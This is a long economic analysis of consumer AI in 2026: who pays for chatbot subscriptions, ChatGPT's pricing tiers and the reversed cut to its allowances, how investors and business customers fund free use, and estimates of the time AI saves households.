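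| Egan and colleagues | April 2026 | Consumers in card records | 2.9% |
| Bank of America Institute | Early 2026 | Customer households | about 3% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | March 2026 | AI users | 25.5% |
| Recon Analytics | Early 2026 | ChatGPT users | about 23% |
| Parks Associates | April to June 2026 | Consumers in homes with internet | 22% |

Because three separate surveys agree, the online sample in the Stanford study can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

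Employers and universities pay for some of these plans, as Parks Associates acknowledges. Recon Analytics says most people with paid access to Microsoft's Copilot have it through a company licence. The effect looks modest for ChatGPT, since business users were only about 15% of its paying users in February. Consumer records also miss subscriptions that self-employed people pay for from a business account. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracks such payments separately.

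App stores and bundles hide other payments. A person who subscribes inside an iPhone app pays Apple, so a search for AI companies' names would miss the charge. Google sells Gemini together with storage and other services, so a customer may truthfully report a paid plan while her bank records show only a payment to Google. None of the bank reports estimates how common this is. Hidden payments would have to make up nearly four fifths of all subscriptions to explain the gap on their own.

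Sharing accounts within a household cannot push the share of adults with access far above the share of households that pay. If a couple shares one plan, both may say they have a subscription while bank records show one payment, but the bank also counts the couple as one household. Sharing could create a large gap only if it happened between households.

A household can also pay with a card from another bank, in which case its own bank's records miss the subscription.

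OpenAI's count suggests that the Stanford share is too high and the card records are too low. The Stanford share implies about 29 million American subscribers to all services, half the number of ChatGPT's paying users worldwide in February. The card records imply about 6 million among adults under 65. Even if all of them paid for ChatGPT, they would be only an eighth of its consumer subscribers, which seems low for a rich country where half of adults use chatbots. The share of adults who pay with their own money is probably above 3% and well below 14%, and on any of these estimates the typical adult pays nothing.

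### What not paying shows

A free version changes what a payment reveals. Let *v*(free) be the monthly value of the free version to a user, *v*(paid) the value of the paid one and *p* the price. She subscribes only if

*v*(paid) − *v*(free) > *p*

Someone who values the free version at $60 a month and the paid one at $75 won't pay $20 to upgrade. Neither will someone who values them at $1 and $3. Both pay nothing, but the first gets $60 of surplus and the second gets $1. A third person who values the free version at nothing and the paid one at $25 will subscribe, although her surplus is only $5.

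The small number of subscribers shows only that most users think the upgrade is worth less than its price, so it neither supports nor refutes the Stanford estimate. A subscriber interviewed by New England Public Media, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, thought the free versions were good enough for most people.

Payment records also provide little information about the users who benefit most. On the reconstructed Stanford curve, 29% of users would refuse $100 to give up AI for a month. In Bank of America's records, 7% of payers, or about 0.2% of households, spend more than $100. Both figures can be true because a company that charges a single price of $20 collects only $20 from a person who would have paid $400.

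Some people don't pay because they get little from AI. In a poll that Bank of America Institute cites, 37% of 5,301 respondents found none of the listed everyday uses practical or helpful. In the Parks Associates survey, 47% of consumers felt they must use AI to stay relevant, so part of what subscribers spend may only keep them from falling behind, without making them much better off.

PNC's higher-income households are more than four times as likely to pay for a subscription as its lower-income ones, yet income made little difference to valuations in the Stanford survey. This may be because $20 is a larger sacrifice for a poorer household, which then settles for the free version. If so, ordinary users still get the value of free access, but the extra value of the paid plans goes mainly to people who are already well off.

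### What free users would pay

In 2026, Recon Analytics asked 24,984 free ChatGPT users what they would be willing to pay. Those who used it several times a day gave an average of $11.80 a month, and those who used it a few times a month gave $4.92. Among the heavy users, 18% said they would never pay, compared with 38% of the casual users.

Recon Analytics sells research to companies that set these prices, and it uses the figures to argue that advertising won't solve the industry's revenue problem. Its public summary omits the wording of the question and the method for choosing respondents. The spread around the averages may also be wide, as it was around the Stanford mean.

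The meaning of the $11.80 depends on how the question was worded. If respondents named a price for the paid plan, it measures only the value of upgrading. If they named a price for keeping ChatGPT at all, it measures the whole value of access and is less than a tenth of the Stanford mean of $124.50. Part of that difference would arise because people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay for it, and part because Recon Analytics left out everyone who already subscribes.

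The heavy users also remain on the free version of ChatGPT, even though it has an $8 plan and they say they would pay more than that on average. A minority with high valuations may be raising the average, or people may overstate what they would spend when they don't have to pay. The $8 plan may also lack what they want, such as freedom from advertising.

What heavy users said they would pay rose with income much more than what casual users said. In households earning $100,000 or more, heavy users would pay $15.17 and casual users $5.09, only 17 cents above the casual average. The share of casual users who would never pay also rose, from 28.8% in spring 2025 to 36.8% a year later. The free version seems to be enough for casual users at any income.

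## Prices and company accounts: who funds cheap access

The free version satisfies casual users because the companies put a good deal into it. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in during the third quarter of 2026, so investors pay for much of its computing. Anthropic's customers come close to covering its costs. How long cheap access lasts therefore differs by company.

### From one paid plan to five

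ChatGPT's US prices range from free to $500 a month. The table combines OpenAI's *Pricing* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, as they stood in late 2026. Codex is a coding agent, ChatGPT Work carries out longer tasks on a user's behalf, and Ultrafast is a speed setting that uses up the allowance on the top models eight times as fast as normal.

| Plan | Price per month | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chats; limited uploads, images, voice, research and Codex |
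| Go | $8 | More uploads, images and voice chats; longer memory |
| Plus | $20 | Advanced reasoning models; more Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Pro 100 | $100 | The strongest reasoning mode, an always-on agent and a larger allowance |
| Pro 200 | $200 | A larger allowance still; Ultrafast for one model in Codex |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance; Ultrafast on the top models |

The free plan runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and excludes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A free user can paste in about 12 pages of text at a time, which is plenty for a letter to a landlord but not enough for a long contract.

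Claude and Gemini also have free versions, and both charged $20 a month for the standard paid plan in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Plus vs. Pro*. That year, Anthropic added plans at $100 and $200, and Google added one at about $250.

Until December 2024, individuals could buy only one ChatGPT plan, Plus at $20. OpenAI then added a $200 plan with unlimited use of its most powerful models (Fortune, 2024). It tried a cheaper plan in India in August 2025 and brought it to the US at $8 in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. The $100 plan came later in 2026 and the $500 plan in September. The prices of Plus and the $200 plan have never changed.

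A range of prices lets a company collect more from people who value the product more. When $20 was the only price, someone who would have paid $400 kept $380 of surplus. With several plans, OpenAI can collect $100 or $200 from that person and $8 from someone who would never have paid $20. But customers will choose a more expensive plan only if its extra value to them exceeds the difference in price, as with the step up from the free version.

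A company can widen the gap in value between its plans by improving the more expensive one or by holding back the cheaper one. Only the second leaves ordinary users worse off, and they cannot tell from the prices which the company has done.

### Half the allowance for $200

In September 2026 OpenAI roughly halved the usage allowance of its $200 ChatGPT plan, measured in "API spend", without changing the price. It stopped selling new $200 subscriptions on 10 September after a rush of demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*. New subscribers could buy nothing above the $100 plan until sales resumed on 30 September with the smaller allowance.

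Software developers use OpenAI's models through its API and pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes. API spend is therefore what a developer would have paid for the same use. This is more than the use costs OpenAI, because API prices include a profit margin.

OpenAI announced the $500 plan at its developer conference on 29 September, the day before sales of the $200 plan resumed. Constantin (2026), in *'A new renaissance of creativity'*, reported from the conference that existing $200 subscribers would move to the lower allowance on 30 October. Anyone who wanted the fastest mode would have to pay two and a half times as much.

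OpenAI responded to complaints by saying that the cut was smaller than it looked. It had just lowered its API prices with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so each dollar of allowance went further. It also promised not to bring back the five-hour usage cap, so subscribers could spend a week's allowance whenever they needed it. In October, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models".

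Whether that reply holds depends on which models a subscriber uses. If *A* is the allowance in API dollars and *c* is the API price of a typical task, she can complete *A*/*c* tasks. Suppose the old allowance was $1,000 a month and a task cost $2. She could then complete 500 tasks a month.

| Allowance | Price per task | Tasks per month |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 | 500 |
| $500 | $2 | 250 |
| $500 | $1 | 500 |
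| $1,000 | $1 | 1,000 |

As OpenAI argued, a subscriber who moved to a model at half the price would have lost nothing, but one who needed a model whose price hadn't fallen would have got half as much for her $200. The last row matters more for who gains from AI, because if OpenAI had left the allowance alone, cheaper models would have doubled what the first subscriber could do. So even by OpenAI's own account, the company was going to keep the saving.

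OpenAI cancelled the cut in usage limits on 29 October, the day before it would have reached existing subscribers, and announced that it was doubling limits on every Pro plan. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, attributes the reversal to complaints from users. The doubling was less general than the announcement suggested. OpenAI says the $100 and $500 plans got twice as much Codex and ChatGPT Work, but on the $200 plan OpenAI doubled the new, lower allowance, which only restored the old one. Plus subscribers got nothing extra.

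So the people who gained were those paying at least $100 a month, about 0.2% of households in Bank of America's records earlier in the year. *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the limits at that plan's launch as 5 times those of Plus for $100 and 20 times for $200. If the same multiples applied in October, the $100 plan now gives 10 times the Plus allowance for 5 times the price, so a heavy user on it gets twice as much per dollar as someone on the $20 plan.

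### What an unchanged price leaves out

Consumer surplus is *v* − *p*, the value to the user minus the price, and price lists show only *p*. ChatGPT Plus still cost $20 in June 2026, when TechRadar's *People are starting to think ChatGPT is too cheap* described users who felt they were getting much more for their money than a year or two earlier. For them, *v* had risen while *p* stayed the same, and inflation had slightly reduced the real price. An index that tracked only subscription prices would have recorded no gain.

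It would also have missed the planned cut to the $200 plan. Subscribers have trouble spotting such changes too, because OpenAI does not publish its allowances as numbers. McNeal notes this about the Pro plans, and it is also true of Plus. In early November, OpenAI was preparing to count ChatGPT and Codex use against a single allowance for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Quick everyday chats would not count. OpenAI expected most subscribers to hit their limits no more often than before, but did not disclose the size of the new allowance.

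About a month later, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that some Plus users were using up their allowance quickly. These complaints come from people who give the assistant long tasks, so they are weak evidence about the typical subscriber. But they show that a plan can become less generous for one kind of user and more generous for another in the same week.

### Who pays for free use

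Businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial site's account of investor documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. That leaves less than $5 billion from consumers, including their subscriptions, or under $1.40 a month for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

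Advertising adds very little so far. OpenAI planned adverts for the Free and Go plans, promised to keep Plus and Pro free of them, and began showing them in February 2026. Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. By August, advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, or around 90 cents for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. Adverts would have to bring in more than 40 times as much to cover OpenAI's present losses.

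Advertising takes users' attention, a burden that doesn't appear in the price. On Facebook that burden seems to be small. The experiment by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found no detectable difference in how much people valued access with and without adverts. Advertising would do more harm in an AI assistant if advertisers could influence its answers, because people ask it which medicine or insurance policy to choose.

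Business customers provide much more of the funding, especially at Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue reportedly comes from businesses, and it has no advertising network, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. An analyst quoted there thinks Claude isn't competitive as a consumer product. Firms that pay for coding and office work provide most of the money for free use of Claude. Google, by contrast, can fund Gemini from the profits of its long-established advertising business.

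When a firm pays for Claude, the money comes from lower profits, a smaller wage bill or higher prices, so the public may unknowingly cover part of the cost of a free chatbot. Firms may also become less willing to pay. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies balking at their bills, and Altman called concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings below 10%.

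Investors cover the rest. In the next table, the adjusted operating result is income from running the business before interest, tax and some other items, notably share-based pay. The OpenAI figures come from 金融界, with second-quarter revenue calculated from the loss and the margin. The Anthropic figures come from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, as reported by Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its third-quarter results come from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

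| 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | $11.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $16.8 billion | about +$1.8 billion |

Leaving out share-based pay makes both companies' results look better, but shareholders bear that cost when new shares dilute their own. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's adjustments turn an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 into a profit of $1.6 billion, though the loss was only about 4% of the period's $16.3 billion revenue. The $80.7 billion net loss that made the headlines was mostly a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares had become more valuable.

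### Answering a request and training the next model

An AI company pays for computing both to train its models and to answer requests. Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion, but answering requests, which engineers call inference, costs money every time someone uses the assistant, so that bill grows with use.

Suppose a company takes in $5 billion a year from a model, and spends $2 billion answering requests and $6 billion training the successor. It reports a loss of $3 billion, even though its users paid $3 billion more than it cost to serve them. The loss comes entirely from training the next model, not from subsidizing current users.

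Some people who follow the industry think this describes OpenAI. One commenter quoted by TechRadar argues that the released models make money and that the losses come from training, hardware and expansion. He may be right about most subscribers, but he is probably wrong about the heaviest users, at least in the past. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because people were using it much more than the company had expected.

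OpenAI's reported loss reflects the combined costs of inference, training, staff and sales, so we can't tell from it who funds cheap access. Its audited accounts for 2025, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest computing supplier.

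Anthropic's figures are more informative because its operating result subtracts research spending as well as inference costs. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing capacity. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. Its customers were by then paying for their own usage, free users' usage, and most or all of the research behind the next model.

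The distinction between inference and training costs matters less over the long run. A company that stopped training would look profitable for a while, then lose its customers to rivals with better models. If it has to keep training to stay in business, prices must eventually cover both costs, or investors must pay for one of them indefinitely.

### How much investors hand to users

Investors literally transfer money to a user when the company spends more on serving her than it earns from her and from advertisers. Nobody outside the companies can measure this, but OpenAI's loss gives an upper limit. Its quarterly loss of $10.9 billion, divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, is about $3 per user per month, or $3.75 with share-based pay included. The true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the loss also includes the cost of training models and winning business customers.

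The median American user in the Stanford survey valued access at $11.48 a month, so the subsidy could account for at most about a quarter of her gain if she costs as much to serve as the average user worldwide. OpenAI's worldwide loss, at its third-quarter rate, is about $44 billion a year, which is also about a quarter of the $172 billion surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate for Americans alone. Even at OpenAI, which loses the most, investors therefore fund only a small part of the gain. Most of the measured surplus exists because the product is worth more to people than it costs to provide, and it would remain if the company charged enough to break even.

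There is hardly any transfer from investors at Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion from them and still held $131 billion, so it had used a net of only about $10 billion of their money since it was founded.

Investors expect to get their money back through higher prices, more customers or cheaper computing, so it will be clear only later whether OpenAI's losses were a gift to its users. If the company becomes very profitable, its users will have received something closer to a loan, which other users may end up repaying. If it fails, users keep the help they received and shareholders bear the loss, as many buyers of technology shares did after 2000.

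Some of those shareholders are ordinary households. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that it set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Small savers could thus have invested up to $16 billion, and they would lose out if Anthropic's users gained too much at the company's expense.

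Anthropic's money can last for some time. Its holdings and the proceeds of its listing add up to more than $200 billion. But it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, and it can't cancel about 70% of them by value, Tully writes. Anthropic can meet those bills only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and it warned investors in the prospectus that it expects its losses to continue.

### Whether prices will stay low

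Competition is the main reason to think prices will stay low. The economist Brad DeLong describes an "Airline Scenario", in which a technology is enormously useful to its customers but earns its suppliers almost nothing. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he argues that the best companies lead by only a few months, partly because a rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. Companies that publish downloadable models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, push prices down further.

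According to Fortune (2026), downloadable models cut the price of inference by 30% to 50% a year. If that continued for three years, a request that costs a cent today would cost between about an eighth and a third of a cent. Everyday uses, such as writing a recipe or a polite email, would gain most because they don't need the best model available. A company that made its free plan much worse would also lose users to rivals that could offer the same service for almost nothing.

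OpenAI's October retreat and Anthropic's results are both consistent with this. OpenAI had a plausible argument for the cut and a waiting list of customers, but still backed down within a month. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 11% in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's.

But a lower price for each request doesn't guarantee a lower bill. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic's revenue to grow despite falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than prices decline. An agent that works for an hour makes many more requests than a person asking questions, so a subscriber can run out of allowance sooner even as each request gets cheaper.

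Falling costs do not always reach the customer. Anthropic went from less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of computing to $2.08 in two quarters, which a firm with no market power could not have done. DeLong has been surprised by this change, and in a later post he attributes Anthropic's profits partly to the collapse in the cost of "intelligence" and partly to business customers who are slow to switch. Consumers can change assistants more easily than a firm that has built its software around one, so this is weaker evidence about consumer plans.

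Listing on the stock market may add to the pressure. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that shareholders' demand for predictable profit will affect how Anthropic prices and packages its products. Forrester is writing for business buyers. Consumers are more likely to see the changes already under way at OpenAI: adverts on the cheap plans, allowances that nobody can check, and the strongest models and fastest speeds reserved for those who pay $100 or more.

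These changes threaten some users much more than others. Most of the surplus in the Stanford survey belongs to the minority who would refuse $500 to give up AI for a month. The $100 to $500 plans are aimed at these people, and a company that sells them better agents at a high price can take a good part of their surplus without affecting other users. The typical user would accept much less to give up AI and has several free alternatives, so their small gain looks secure. The total national surplus could then fall sharply while the typical person's benefit hardly changed.

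The one exception is uses where people compete. If the free assistant keeps improving but the $200 one improves faster, a student or job applicant on the free plan gets better help each year but falls further behind those who pay. The experiments on parents' willingness to pay for premium AI suggest that many would feel this as a loss.

### Costs to people who never subscribe

AI can also raise prices for people who don't use it. Data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips, which can make phones more expensive. They also use a lot of electricity, and Bharwani and colleagues count higher electricity bills among AI's costs to households. But bills also rise because of gas prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines. A data centre can raise bills where power is scarce or where a utility spreads the cost of new lines over all its customers. It can also hold bills down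 if the grid has spare capacity and the data centre pays a large share of the grid's fixed costs. We can't tell from a rise in bills during a building boom whether data centres raised them or held them down, and the answer probably differs between utilities.

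## Records of home use: time saved outside paid work, and who saves it

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from the computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They found that people use ChatGPT at home mostly for schoolwork, job searches and looking things up, and that households spend much more time on online entertainment after they start using it. Their evidence on what people use ChatGPT for is good, but the time savings they infer are too large to believe.

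### How the study compares households

The records come from Comscore, which measures website audiences. It gives households free software or similar rewards for letting it log every website they visit and how long they stay. Blank and colleagues excluded computers owned by employers. Their main analysis compares how 42,886 households browsed in 2024 with how they browsed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

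The researchers used an OpenAI model to label the 160,000 most visited websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites include those for shopping, education, job hunting, health and household business. Leisure sites include games, social media and television. The labels are crude because they ignore what a person does on a site. Google counts as productive even when someone is looking up a film star, and Facebook counts as leisure even when someone is selling a pram.

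Comparing ChatGPT users with other people would mislead. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites, without the one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes people more likely to use ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect their browsing. Their instrument, which they call a household's exposure, was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT can do most of what visitors come for.

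The estimate is then a division. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of exposure, the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT was 1.9 percentage points higher, and leisure browsing grew by about 2.9% more. If ChatGPT is the only link between the two, the extra leisure came entirely from the extra users:

effect of ChatGPT on the logarithm of leisure time = 0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

A rise of 1.5 in the logarithm means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. The next table gives the results for each kind of site, with 95% ranges recalculated from the published test statistics.

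| Time on the home computer | Estimated change with ChatGPT | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure sites | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 19 times |
| Productive sites, including ChatGPT | no change | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| Mixed sites | 0.75 times as much | 0.2 to 2.6 times |
| All sites | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 10 times |

So "no change" in productive time is compatible with that time falling by more than half or more than doubling. The estimates for shares of browsing time are more precise. Leisure's share rose by 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by about 21.

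The estimates are also hard to reconcile. In 2021, productive sites took up about 55% of browsing time and mixed sites about 27%, leaving less than a fifth for leisure. For a household with that mix, 4.5 times as much leisure browsing would raise total browsing by about two thirds at most, far short of 3.5 times. Households differ, and the method measures the effect only on those whose exposure led them to use ChatGPT, but a mismatch this large is a reason to distrust the size of the estimates.

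### What people were doing when they used ChatGPT

Blank and colleagues could not see what people typed into ChatGPT, so they looked at the other sites open in the same half-hour. About 80% of browsing time in those half-hours went to productive sites. That is 25 percentage points higher than the share for people of similar age and income who never used ChatGPT and were online at the same time of day and week.

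About half of the 30 sites most strongly associated with ChatGPT use are for courses, textbooks or homework, and others are for job hunting, design or writing. Students therefore account for much of the home use in these records, and they may not benefit from finishing an essay sooner if they learn less from it.

### How browsing time became a productivity gain

To estimate how much time ChatGPT saves, Blank and colleagues first measured how households normally divide extra time online. They used rain, which keeps people indoors and at their computers. When rain raises total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rises by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. By that pattern, households whose leisure browsing rose 4.5-fold should have spent about 2.8 times as long on productive sites. Their time on those sites did not increase, so Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT let them do the same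 tasks in much less time. The researchers' preferred estimate is an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%.

Other assumptions in the same calculation give anything from 1% to 176%. But the larger problem is what these percentages measure. Blank and colleagues call them "scaled" gains, and in their model the relationship is roughly

1 + scaled gain = (how many times faster tasks become)^(1 − η)

where η describes how readily a household takes on more tasks when each one gets quicker. At the midpoint the researchers chose, 1 − η is about 0.16. Doing tasks twice as fast would then cut the time spent on them by only about a tenth, because the household would do many more of them. Working backwards, a scaled gain of 76% means that tasks became about 32 times faster, and one of 176% means more than 500 times faster. No combination of assumptions in the study's table gives a speed-up of less than about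 23 times.

Answering a single question can get that much quicker. Blank and colleagues give the example of researching a leaking tap, which might once have taken half an hour of plumbing forums and videos and now takes two minutes. But their figure is an average over all productive browsing, including shopping and coursework. They describe it as roughly a doubling of efficiency and compare it with workplace experiments that found improvements of 25% to 56%. The comparison doesn't hold, because those experiments measured actual speed or output.

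The most likely explanation is that the method exaggerates the rise in leisure. Dividing by 0.019 multiplies everything, including errors, by about 53. If exposed households increased their leisure browsing by 1% more than others for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be about 1.7 times too large. For example, some students who did coursework on the family computer in 2021 may have finished school by 2024 and now use it mainly for games.

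Blank and colleagues answer part of this well. They allowed for the broad types of site each household visited, and exposed households' browsing was not already diverging in the year before ChatGPT came out. The extra leisure also appeared mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use was growing fastest. This evidence makes some real effect likely but doesn't establish its size. An earlier version of the study, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025), used a different base period and design and reported that productive time fell, whereas the 2026 version reports no change.

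### Phones and time offline

If time on productive sites didn't fall, the extra hours of leisure must have come from something the records leave out, such as phones, television, sleep or time with other people. Schubert offers one explanation in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*: time online in general "becomes more attractive". Some households may also have moved their streaming from a phone to a laptop, which the records would show as new leisure even though the household's free time hadn't changed.

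The records also count people as non-users if they use ChatGPT only in a phone app or use only Gemini. By the end of 2024, just 16.3% of the households had opened ChatGPT on the computer Comscore was tracking. The records stop there, before most of the growth in use that the surveys and company figures cover.

More time on games and social media isn't always a benefit. In the social media experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average user would have paid to have everyone in the study leave TikTok and Instagram. The browsing records support the claim that assistants help people with chores and study at home, but they don't show how many hours a typical person saves.

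### Why the gain stays out of wages and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces, and it leaves out nearly all the unpaid work people do for their own households. If a man used to spend four hours on his tax return and now spends one, neither GDP nor his wage changes, because nobody pays him for that time.

GDP can even fall when a household gains. Suppose a man used to pay a tax preparer $200 and now does his own return in an hour with a free assistant. He is better off if he values that hour at less than $200, but GDP is $200 lower until he spends the money on something else. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, Ford and Ford (2026) found that 4.6% of US adults lived in a household that had recently used AI for a task it would otherwise have hired someone to do.

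Time saved at home can raise pay indirectly if people use it to work more paid hours or train for a better job. People often visit course and job-hunting sites around the time they use ChatGPT, but Blank and colleagues had no data on earnings. People can save time at home without earning more, so flat pay in payroll records is not evidence against those savings.

### Income and education

Adults in richer households are much more likely to use AI. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used it in the past two months, by their own account, compared with 42% in households earning less than $25,000. The Bureau collected these figures in June 2025 and released them in April 2026 (*June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse*, Census Bureau, 2026). Use has since grown. In May 2026, 65% of all US adults had used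 an AI platform in the past week, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026).

According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, the Census question also covered use by anyone in the household. A father who has never opened ChatGPT counts as a user if his daughter does her homework with it. Since richer households tend to have more people, the gap between rich and poor individuals is probably smaller than the gap in the headline figures.

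Ford and Ford analysed 7,209 individual responses to the same survey. Their figures differ slightly from Bailey's, probably because they dropped incomplete answers.

| Household income | Used AI | Education of respondent | Used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 39% | No college | 42% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 57% | Some college | 55% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 66% | Bachelor's degree | 71% |
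| $150,000 or more | 76% | Graduate degree | 80% |

Income and education each affected whether households used AI after Ford and Ford allowed for the other. Among households that already used AI, though, income made little difference to how many kinds of task they used it for, which averaged 2.4 out of seven. Poorer households may still get less from each use. Bailey reports that 53% of users in the top income group said AI made them more productive, compared with 30% in the bottom group.

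The gap is wider for daily use. Bailey cites a poll of US and UK workers by the Financial Times and the research firm Focaldata, in which more than 60% of high earners used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners. The poll covered only workers, and office jobs give people more reason to use AI daily. The Washington Times (2026) reports a Federal Reserve survey in which US workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI on the job as those with a high school diploma.

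The main assistants have free versions, so cost explains little of the income gap in whether people use AI at all. Differences in exposure, meaning how much use households would have for ChatGPT, accounted for only 2% to 8% of the income gap in ever having used it, according to the 2025 version of the browsing study. Of the non-users in Ford and Ford's data who gave a clear answer, 32% had deliberately opted out of AI.

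Blank and colleagues describe a growing divide in ChatGPT use between high-income and low-income households. The gap did widen in percentage points, from 4.9 in late 2023 to 7 a year later. But use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, which started from a lower base, so high-income households went from being 1.7 times as likely to have used ChatGPT to 1.5 times as likely.

Most users at every income level do little with AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed Americans in March and April 2026 for the research group Epoch AI and asked those who had used AI in the past week about the day they used it most. On that day, 62% had used it for only one or two quick tasks, and 6% had used it heavily. The typical user may save some minutes a week but is unlikely to save hours a day.

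### Putting a dollar value on saved hours

Two estimates from July 2026 put a dollar value on saved time. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, values the time AI saves across 86 countries at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their GDP. *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026), a sponsored report by the consultancy PwC, values AI's benefit to US households at up to $330 billion a year.

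| | Fan and Nguyen | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | Claude's own estimate for each type of task | 18% to 42% of the time spent on unpaid household work |
| Value of an hour | Wage for the matching occupation in each country | Average US wage, of which 27% counts |
| Number of users or uses | 800 million AI conversations a week | 40% adoption, expected by 2031 |
| Total per year | $2.7 trillion | up to $330 billion |

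Fan and Nguyen started from samples of a million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had matched to the tasks of different occupations. For changing existing software, Claude estimated that a person would need 3.54 hours alone and 0.3 hours with AI, a saving of 3.24 hours. This task made up 4.3% of conversations, or about 34 million of the 800 million a week. At the US wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. For the full estimate, Fan and Nguyen repeated the calculation for every task and country, using local wages.

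The figure of 800 million conversations a week is an estimate, based on Fan and Nguyen's assumptions that Claude handles 200 million a week and has 25% of the market. They took the 25% from data on business customers, although the conversations come from the consumer website. Other plausible values give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Fan and Nguyen present the result as indicative, not as a measure of GDP, and leave open whether workers or firms get the gain.

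A comparison with the Stanford survey suggests that the method overstates the benefit to users. A quarter of $2.7 trillion, divided among the 18.9 million monthly users on which Fan and Nguyen based their estimate of Claude's traffic, is about $3,000 per user per month. In the survey, the average American user would have given up every AI tool for $124.50 a month, with answers capped at $500. Employers may receive some of the difference, and Claude's users probably rely on AI more than most people do. But much of the difference is probably because people ask an assistant to do things they would never have spent three hours on themselves.

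Some of this "labour" is also home use. When a pupil asks Claude for help with coursework, the conversation counts as education work and adds 2.5 hours at an education worker's wage. A tenant's question about her lease may likewise count as legal work. This matters for the finding that the gains go mainly to well-paid occupations, because the time saved is classified by the kind of work Claude did, not by the jobs of the people who asked for it. In the US, professionals are 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time saved, and some of that may be ordinary people getting professional help they couldn't afford before.

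High-income countries account for 96% of the total gains, partly because an hour saved there is valued at a higher wage. But their gains are also larger relative to GDP, at about 4.2%, compared with 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The data exclude China, where Anthropic doesn't operate.

PwC started with the roughly four hours a day that an average American adult spends on unpaid household work. Its calculation for each household is

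value = (hours saved × wage + costs avoided) × realization factor

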